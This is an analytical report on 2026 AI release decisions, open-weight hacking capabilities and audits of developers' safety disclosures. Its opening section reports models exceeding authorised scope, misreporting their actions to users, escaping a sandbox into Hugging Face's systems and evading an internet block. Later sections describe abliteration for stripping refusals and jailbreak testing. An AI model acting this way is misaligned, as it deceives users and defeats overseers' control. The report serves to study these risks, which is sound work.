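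Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users false accounts of its actions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

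Jain described a trade-off in reducing what OpenAI calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A model that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also look for a way around a locked file or a missing permission. Exceeding its permission is worse if the model also misreports what it did, because users who cannot watch every step rely on its report and would have no reason to check.

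The decision came during a run of incidents with OpenAI's models. In July, the company disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September, a research model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The company then paused training and testing of its most powerful models. OpenAI says the research model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

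OpenAI planned to study the causes of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults and use the model as the base for further training and later GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of the *Journal*'s report.

### Three grounds for keeping a model back

| Model | Who decided | Harm they wanted to prevent | What outsiders could not check |
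|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Attackers using the model to break into software | Most of the flaws the model had found |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Foreign military intelligence using the models | The evidence for that risk |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model exceeding its permissions and misreporting its work | The test results and the standard it failed |

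The three reasons for withholding or withdrawing a model call for different remedies. If the danger is misuse, the developer can limit the model to people it trusts or add filters for everyone else, and Anthropic did both. If the danger is a foreign intelligence service, the government has to keep out particular users. A ban on all foreign nationals is a crude way to do this because it covers Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's foreign engineers but does not stop a spy from paying an American for access. If the danger is that the model exceeds its permissions, vetting users does little, because the model can do this while working for an honest user. The developer has to retrain the model or restrict what it can access.

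Outsiders had the most evidence about Mythos Preview, from its long system card and AISI's tests. But Anthropic's largest claim, that the model had found thousands of zero-days, was the hardest to verify at the time, because the company could not safely publish the details before the software's makers had fixed the flaws. Outsiders could test the public Fable 5 model in the three days before the shutdown, but they could not examine the government's reasoning. Most of what they learned about Amazon's findings came from Anthropic, which had an interest in making those findings look minor.

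OpenAI published the least about its reasons. Jain's remarks, as quoted by CBS News and Mint, include no failure rates and no threshold that the model missed. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which makes its stated reason more believable, but outsiders cannot tell how its standard for GPT-6.1 Astra compares with the one it applied to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but according to Mint, AISI found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra despite having rated it "critical" for cybersecurity.

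## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: safety measures in Chinese open-weight releases

On 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 because of a US government order, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and the company helped build GLM-130B. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and no results of its own on hacking or safeguards.

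Chinese developers took more care with later models that year. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. In October, its competitor Moonshot said that it had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

CAISI measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability partly with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The model must build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score is the share of 16 milestones reached, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. With their filters off, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Across all its hacking tests, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude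 Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

The British institute reached a similar estimate with different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks that a model could attempt five times each. GLM-5.2 again did about as well as Opus 4.6. In the network attack simulation "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gives the simulation result less weight because the institute has far fewer simulations than short tasks. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that GLM-5.2 was weaker in long attacks. The model showed technical depth comparable to Opus 4.6 on limited tasks but solved none of the challenges in a test of longer scenarios.

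The assessments seem to conflict on how often GLM-5.2 refuses. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, gave the model hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

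CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an attack without stating a criminal purpose. A possible explanation is that the model responds to what users say about their intentions, which an attacker can leave out.

GLM-5.2 was better protected against hijacking than DeepSeek's earlier models, which had been very vulnerable to it. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried worked, but CAISI's own automated attacks were eventually more successful against GLM-5.2 than against the American models.

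Frequent refusals can also hinder legitimate security work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails had stopped American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

### GLM-5.3 from launch to open weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August through its own coding products. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. The company had let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved more than Z.ai had intended.

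Z.ai planned a staged release of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners would test the model in controlled settings, API access would follow, and Z.ai would publish the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. It expected this to take two weeks. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

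On its own service, Z.ai ran a classifier and a program that monitors the model's reasoning for signs of harmful hacking. For the downloadable version, it relied on "deep safety alignment", its term for further training meant to reduce abuse without making the model refuse legitimate security work. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes these measures.

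Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, only 53 were public at launch, and Z.ai withheld details of the rest until it had notified the projects. A companion service, OpenVuln, lets open-source maintainers submit their code for a scan.

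The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. They contain 753 billion parameters. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), running them requires at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary personal computer has.

Z.ai did not delay the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which it had been testing anonymously on public platforms as "Ox Alpha". It published them in the same week that it revealed the model's identity, while the weights of the larger GLM-5.3 were still due. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Most of the early downloads were therefore of the model that Z.ai had not delayed, though a weaker model may not need the same precautions.

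### The hacking scores and what came with the weights

The *GLM-5.3* model card includes three hacking tests. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn flaws into attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
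| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The card labels the Claude column Fable 5, but eWeek calls the model Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards. Mythos 5 seems more likely, because Fable 5 would have passed many of these requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the best American models at finding flaws, but clearly worse at exploiting them. Z.ai made these measurements itself, but they are credible. Its ExploitBench figures for two older models, 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3, match the 24 and 32 percent in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

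The comparison with Mythos Preview is more worrying because GLM-5.3 scored nearly as high on ExploitBench. Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent in CAISI's run. The set-ups differed, and a test of exploits in one browser component is weak evidence of how well a model can carry out long attacks on a network. Still, by this measure, anyone could download a model roughly as good at writing exploits as the one Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release less than five months earlier.

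The card has no results from safety tests. It omits refusal rates, the security partners' findings and the results of the red-team tests for which Z.ai had delayed the weights. The hacking scores do serve as dangerous-capability results, which is more than DeepSeek published for R1. They show what GLM-5.3 could do for an attacker, but not whether two weeks of work had made it less likely to help one.

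### Which safeguards survive a download

Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that no developer can guarantee control over changes to a model once its weights are public. The remaining protection depends on where each safeguard is implemented.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and monitors | Screen every request | Absent, unless the new operator adds some |
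| Account closures | Possible | Impossible |
| Trained refusals | Active | Active at first, but cheap to remove |
| Hacking material left out of training | Limits the model's skill | Still limits it, until someone trains the model further |
| Licence terms | Apply to customers | Apply to everyone, but mostly deter businesses that operate openly |

Refusals are easy to remove even without retraining. A technique called abliteration finds the pattern of activity inside the model that goes with refusing and suppresses it. Attackers often don't need abliteration. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

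An operator can restore some protection by adding a classifier such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. This helps a company that wants to offer a downloaded model to its customers safely, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads the model to hack a hospital, because that person will not install the classifier.

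Z.ai also changed the licence. GLM-5.2 was released under the standard MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 has its own, which closely follows the MIT text and adds a condition for businesses that host the model for others. Those above a revenue threshold must undergo a security review by Z.ai, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The condition could matter because few people own the hardware to run a model this large, so many will use it through such a host. It also gives Z.ai some power over companies that compete with its own hosted service. It does not restrict a criminal group or an intelligence agency that runs the model on its own servers.

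### The argument over a fixed delay

Inferential Gap, a newsletter on Chinese AI, welcomed Z.ai's decision overall but said the company should not have committed to a date. Z.ai had said it would publish the weights when testing was complete, and also in about two weeks. If a red team had found a serious problem on the thirteenth day, Z.ai would have had to miss its date or publish the weights anyway.

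Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on schedule. The model may have passed every test, or the tests may have had no bearing on the date, and outsiders can't tell which without published results. Z.ai also did not say whether it would test deliberately modified copies, though Inferential Gap calls such testing best practice for open weights.

In July, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie announced plans to spend about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. This is some reason to take the company's intentions seriously. But Z.ai has a poor record on an earlier safety pledge, and a budget for future research does not show how it tested this model.

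The best argument for the delay, even a fixed one, is that it gave defenders time. Security partners could use GLM-5.3 for two weeks before attackers had an unrestricted copy, and maintainers could have their code scanned. AISI makes a similar argument about the whole gap between closed and open models, which it calls preparation time for defenders. GLM-5.3 is also strongest at finding flaws, which helps defenders because a maintainer who wants to repair a flaw only has to find it, while an attacker also has to exploit it.

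Z.ai went further and presented the open release itself as a defence, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, similarly argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own models had recently broken into Hugging Face, but his concern has some support. That same month, researchers at the company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

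Papadatos's point about speed is the strongest objection to the two-week plan. More than 2,300 of the flaws in Z.ai's ledger were still secret at the launch, and a project that learns of a flaw has to write a fix and then wait for users to install it. Some of that could happen in two weeks, but surely not most of it. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August might have been able to rediscover some of those flaws. The delay was better for defenders than immediate publication, but much too short to protect those who are slow to update.

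### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot had a similar gap between hosted access and open weights in July, but did not present it as a safety measure. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model in between, which shows how such a gap can let governments tell the public what a model can do before its release becomes irreversible.

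Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot changed the training itself. Its staff found that hacking material had got into both the text used midway through training and the environments where the model practises tasks for rewards. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed it from both and kept the general programming material. Z.ai had done almost the opposite with GLM-5.3, by adding practice at finding flaws.

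Moonshot measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. The unrestricted version scored 90.5 percent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent.

The method is best judged against the unrestricted version, and by that standard it worked to some extent, doubling the share of the test that the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. But K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, according to Moonshot. This fits Anthropic's earlier conclusion about Mythos Preview, that hacking depends largely on general coding skill. Filtering the training data alone probably can't keep a model poor at hacking if its developer also makes it much better at programming.

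The protection that the filtering did provide should last longer than a trained refusal, because abliteration can't supply knowledge the model never acquired. But the filtering also gives defenders a weaker tool.

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If the frontier includes hosted models, an open model could nearly match the best of them and still meet this standard. Because hosted models have filters and account checks, an open model that only equals them can still give attackers something they did not have before. The limit also rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November.

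### Worst-case tests and stages without a fixed end

OpenAI had used a different method in August 2025, when it fine-tuned copies of its gpt-oss models as an attacker might, trying to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, its researchers gave the model a web browser and rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles. The copies still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "high" danger level in both areas. This result contributed to the decision to release the weights.

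Such a test suits an open release much better than a count of refusals, because it measures what the model can still do after its refusals are removed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also describes such work as especially important for open-weight models, because attackers can work directly on the weights with few restrictions. The test can also change the decision to release. If the copies had reached the "high" level, OpenAI would have had a clear reason to withhold the weights.

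GLM-5.3 shows how such a test can underestimate what a model can be trained to do. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through post-training alone. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another well-funded group could in principle have done the same. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have revealed this only if the testers had trained the model as well, and for as long, as Z.ai did two months later. The test therefore estimates the worst case only for a given budget and the training methods available at the time, and the estimate becomes less reliable as those methods improve.

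Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has proposed releasing models in stages. Inferential Gap quotes the company as saying that these stages are "not a fixed sequence that automatically ends with releasing the model's weights". Whether a model moves to the next stage should depend on what the company learns about it and on whether the world is ready. For a model like GLM-5.3, readiness could mean that the projects in the ledger had fixed most of their flaws.

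This answers the main objection to Z.ai's plan, but it has the same problem as the GPT-2 release, when OpenAI never said which results would make it stop. A developer with no deadline can keep its best model for paying customers and call this a safety measure. It could avoid suspicion of doing so by publishing, before testing begins, which results would lead it to release a model or hold it back. OpenAI came closest to this with gpt-oss, because it had defined the danger level before it ran the test.

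## Audits that count what developers disclose

Several of the releases examined so far drew attention because a safety report was late or missing, so they cannot show how common such gaps are. Some groups have measured disclosure more systematically, by reviewing hundreds of releases or by scoring companies against a fixed list of questions. The share found to include safety information ranges from 3.6 percent of releases to 75 percent of model cards, largely because the groups count different things.

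### The SemiAnalysis count of Chinese releases

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a review of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how the firm's researchers listed 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded each model's release date, its licence and the availability of its weights. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a document only if it gave a figure or a substantive finding for a named model on a topic such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements that a company had tested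 its models did not count. For example, a public DeepSeek document mentions safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this is not a result for a particular model.

The Indian Express reports the counts, which leave 13 releases unexplained.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
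| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither a qualifying result nor "no disclosure" | 13 | 1.5% |

The documents for those 13 probably mentioned safety only in general terms, or gave a result that the researchers could not match to one model. Counting all 13 would have raised the share with a result only from 3.6 to 5.1 percent.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three main severe risks: hacking, biological harm and loss of human control. For GLM-5.3, for example, Z.ai published hacking scores but nothing on the other two risks.

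Eduardo Baptista of Reuters stresses that the count measures publication, not testing. This is its main limitation, because a company can test a model and keep the results to itself. The count may also miss results published outside the companies' own documents. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results.

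Technical papers can also describe risks outside their test results. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville found Chinese developers describing agents that exploited network access in their test environments and, in some cases, crashed internal systems. An audit's result can also depend on when the auditors looked, because developers can remove disclosures. Colville notes that Z.ai has removed the public ledger of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 from its website and now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

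The sample has two limits as evidence about Chinese AI as a whole. It covers more than five years, so the overall percentage would hide any recent improvement. It also includes only commercial companies, not Peng Cheng Laboratory, BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it cannot show whether state-linked institutes disclose more or less than private firms.

The report gives no comparable figures for American developers. The 3.6 percent figure is not comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, because it covers everything the Chinese companies released, while the cards cover selected major models.

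### The denominator problem

SemiAnalysis counted each release separately and did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. This choice can change the percentage a great deal. Suppose a company publishes a flagship with full safety results and nine smaller variants without any. It scores 10 percent by release but 100 percent by model family, since all ten belong to one family. A competitor that publishes the same flagship and safety report, but no variants, scores 100 percent on both measures.

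Counting model families instead of releases could change the SemiAnalysis figure considerably. If the 857 releases belonged to families of ten on average, there would be about 86 families, and the 31 releases with results could cover as many as 31 of them, or 36 percent. The average of ten is only an assumption, and several of the results may belong to the same family. According to Arab 48, SemiAnalysis warned against using each company's percentage to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

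The better unit for an audit to count depends on the risk. For dangerous capabilities, a flagship model's results often also apply to its weaker variants, much as o3's results did to GPT-4.1. Each variant needs its own refusal tests, however, because a version adapted for programming may answer requests that the flagship refused.

Scores by release or by model family don't reflect how many people use each model. GLM-5.3-Flash had almost five times as many early downloads as the larger GLM-5.3. If an audit found results only for the larger model, the pair would score 50 percent by release and 100 percent by family, but only 18 percent by downloads. Auditors could report all three figures with little extra work.

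### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this problem by scoring each of 13 companies once, mainly on its flagship model. It uses 100 indicators, each describing something a company could disclose, and only some of them concern safety. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power, and others cover how the company distributes the model and what happens once people use it.

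The researchers asked the companies to submit reports on their own practices, and seven did. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers collected the information themselves, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 2023's 37. The paper's summary gives the 2025 average as 40, and the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives it as 41.

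The 2025 edition changed both the indicators and the companies, so the 17-point drop does not show that the industry became that much less transparent in a year. The researchers revised the indicators for the first time, adding new topics and requiring more useful information for some of the old ones. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and scored poorly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the drop.

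Part of the remaining drop in scores probably reflects companies disclosing less. Of the nine companies that the index covered in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four lost fewer than 10 each. Stricter indicators could explain part of this, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

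The scores also show how wide the split among open developers is.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Open, high-scoring | IBM, AI21 Labs | 81 |
| Open, low-scoring | DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 30 |
| Closed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer, xAI | About 35 |

The five open developers average about 50, but without IBM, whose 95 is the highest score in the index's history, they average about 39. Who a company sells to may affect its score more than whether it releases its model weights. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions before they buy.

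American companies scored higher on average than companies from other countries, mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models and how the companies handle the consequences. But the two lowest scorers were also American. Only four companies were from outside the United States, so the scores of one or two could change the comparison.

Another weakness of the index is that effort affects the score. Companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher. In 2024, 74 percent of the companies contacted submitted a report, but only 30 percent did in 2025. A lower score can therefore reflect less interest in the index as well as less openness towards the public.

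The choice of questions matters even more, as xAI's results show. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to read the public documentation for each of 50 models and judge, by majority vote, whether each topic was covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Tests of safety and of critical risks account for 45 percent of the total score, and energy use for 1 percent. xAI scored about 80 percent on this scale but 14 out of 100 on Stanford's index.

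The two results don't necessarily conflict. Mamirov and colleagues say the documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which earn points on their scale. Stanford's index also covers many other subjects. Readers who want to know whether xAI publishes safety tests need a different score from readers who want to know where it got its training data.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

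The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices as well as their disclosures. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports on 37 indicators in six domains, and sent the companies a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

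| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
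| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment is the domain closest to the contents of a safety report. It covers dangerous-capability evaluations, how hard the company tried to bring out a model's full abilities, and whether outsiders tested the model or reviewed the results. All three Chinese companies and the French company Mistral failed it, and Meta and xAI did only slightly better. The clearest division here is between three leading American companies and everyone else, rather than between the United States and China.

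The overall grade measures disclosure poorly because it also covers many other things. The domain on current harms includes how well models do on safety benchmarks, how the company responded to serious incidents and whether it supplies the military. Even the domain on information sharing includes the company's position on AI laws.

The experts could also decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, which makes some grades hard to interpret. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and the institute says all three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- in the safety frameworks domain, and DeepSeek received an F. There may be good reasons for the difference, but readers can't work them out from the grading rule.

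The institute also builds part of its own policy position into the scoring. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company that considers such a ban misguided loses credit, however much it publishes. The institute also recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat from an earlier commitment to pause.

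This probably has little effect on the order of the companies. The statement is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would account for less than 2 percent of the overall grade. The domain on existential safety, which covers how companies would control systems that match or exceed human abilities, has more influence. But dropping that domain and averaging the other five letter grades leaves the top four companies and the bottom three in the same order, and only swaps Z.ai and Alibaba, which were almost tied. The institute's outlook has more effect on how severe the grades look, since no company got better than a D+ on existential safety.

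Like SemiAnalysis, the institute relied mainly on public information. It acknowledges that it often could not tell whether a company did little or only disclosed little, and that it had to assume official reports were truthful.

### Model cards and release reports

Audits that look for safety wording produce much higher figures than audits that look for results. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card. The researchers searched the cards for keywords from a list of AI risks published by NIST, the American standards agency, and reported that 376 models, or 75.2 percent, had safety-specific fields. The most common subjects were information security (288 models), chemical, biological,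 radiological and nuclear dangers (256), and harmful bias (183).

A keyword in a model card does not show that anyone tested the model. Chae and colleagues note that many cards only warn that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or the conditions in which the model fails. SemiAnalysis would have counted such a card as having no result. The two samples also differ, but the contrast between 75.2 and 3.6 percent illustrates how much easier it is to mention a risk than to measure it.

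The number of safety keywords in a model card depended mainly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. Popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1 percent of the variation. Having many users evidently does not lead a developer to write more about risk, and models whose cards contain little about safety still become popular.

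Some of this pattern could come from companies reusing text across their model cards. The Qwen family alone supplied 96 of the 500 models, and a company that uses the same text for each variant is counted many times. Meta did well here but scored poorly in Stanford's index. Its cards can mention many risks while the company discloses little about its data or how its models are used.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 model release reports to see what developers had measured on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who label data or moderate content. For each subject, a report received 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Individual researchers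 assigned the scores, and others cross-checked them.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 per subject, below the score for a vague mention, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.62. The gap exaggerates the difference in quality, because the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for work on these subjects. A paper about bias in language models will contain a result on bias, whereas a release report that omits bias scores 0 on it. Outsiders can test a published model for bias, but only the developer knows how many people labelled its data and under what conditions.

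Reporting on bias and environmental costs also declined over time. Meta's early Llama models earned the top score for reporting on bias, but Llama 4 scored only 1. Reuel and colleagues asked developers why in interviews. One called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said that companies leave out environmental costs to avoid looking bad. The interviews were few and anonymous, but they suggest that developers sometimes omit a subject because they see no benefit in covering it, rather than because they cannot measure it.

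Government-affiliated organisations in the study averaged 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.55 for industry and 0.77 for universities. The difference of 0.19 between government and industry is small on that scale, and not every state-linked developer scored low. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes Falcon, scored 0.64.

The study left severe risks such as biological weapons out of its scoring, which is its biggest omission for a comparison of safety reports. This helps explain why Anthropic, which publishes some of the longest safety reports, scored only 0.51, while DeepSeek scored 0.77. Anthropic came first and DeepSeek second to last under the Future of Life Institute's criteria, which include severe risks.

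### Agreement between the audits and the missing comparison

The audits all found that detailed results are much rarer than general statements about safety. SemiAnalysis found this for Chinese releases, Chae and colleagues for popular open-weight models, and Reuel and colleagues for release reports from many countries. Stanford's researchers found that companies usually publish risk evaluations for their flagship models, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company in Stanford's index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

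The audits also all show that disclosure depends heavily on the individual company. American companies hold both the highest and some of the lowest places in Stanford's index and in the Future of Life Institute's. Companies that publish weights differ almost as widely. Whether a model is Chinese or has open weights is therefore, on its own, a weak predictor of how much its developer discloses.

The strongest evidence for a difference between countries is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published dangerous-capability results for some of their major models, while SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published a comparable set for a frontier text model. The denominator problem does not affect this finding, because a single such report from any of the nine companies would have contradicted it. But the comparison is with the most thorough developers in one country,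 so it provides little evidence about typical releases in either.

None of the audits measures how often American and Chinese developers publish safety results by the day of release.

| Audit | What it counts | Developers | How it treats safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Releases | Chinese only | Requires a result for the named model |
| Stanford's index | Companies | Several countries | Includes them among 100 indicators |
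| Future of Life Institute | Companies | Several countries | Grades them in one of six domains |
| Chae and colleagues | Popular open-weight models | Several countries | Counts safety wording, even without a test |
| Reuel and colleagues | Release reports | Several countries | Scores social impacts, not severe risks |

The most direct remedy would be to apply SemiAnalysis's definition to American releases from the same years. Auditors would have to count GPT-4.1 as a release without its own report, for example, and decide whether each small version of an American model is a separate release. They would also need to give the results both by release and by model family.

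A fair comparison would also match models by capability, access and date. A small open-weight model from 2023 and a leading hosted model from 2026 need different tests, and safety reports became much longer between those years. Comparing Chinese and American open-weight models of similar ability, released within a few months of each other, would show whether the developer's country still made a difference when these other factors were similar.
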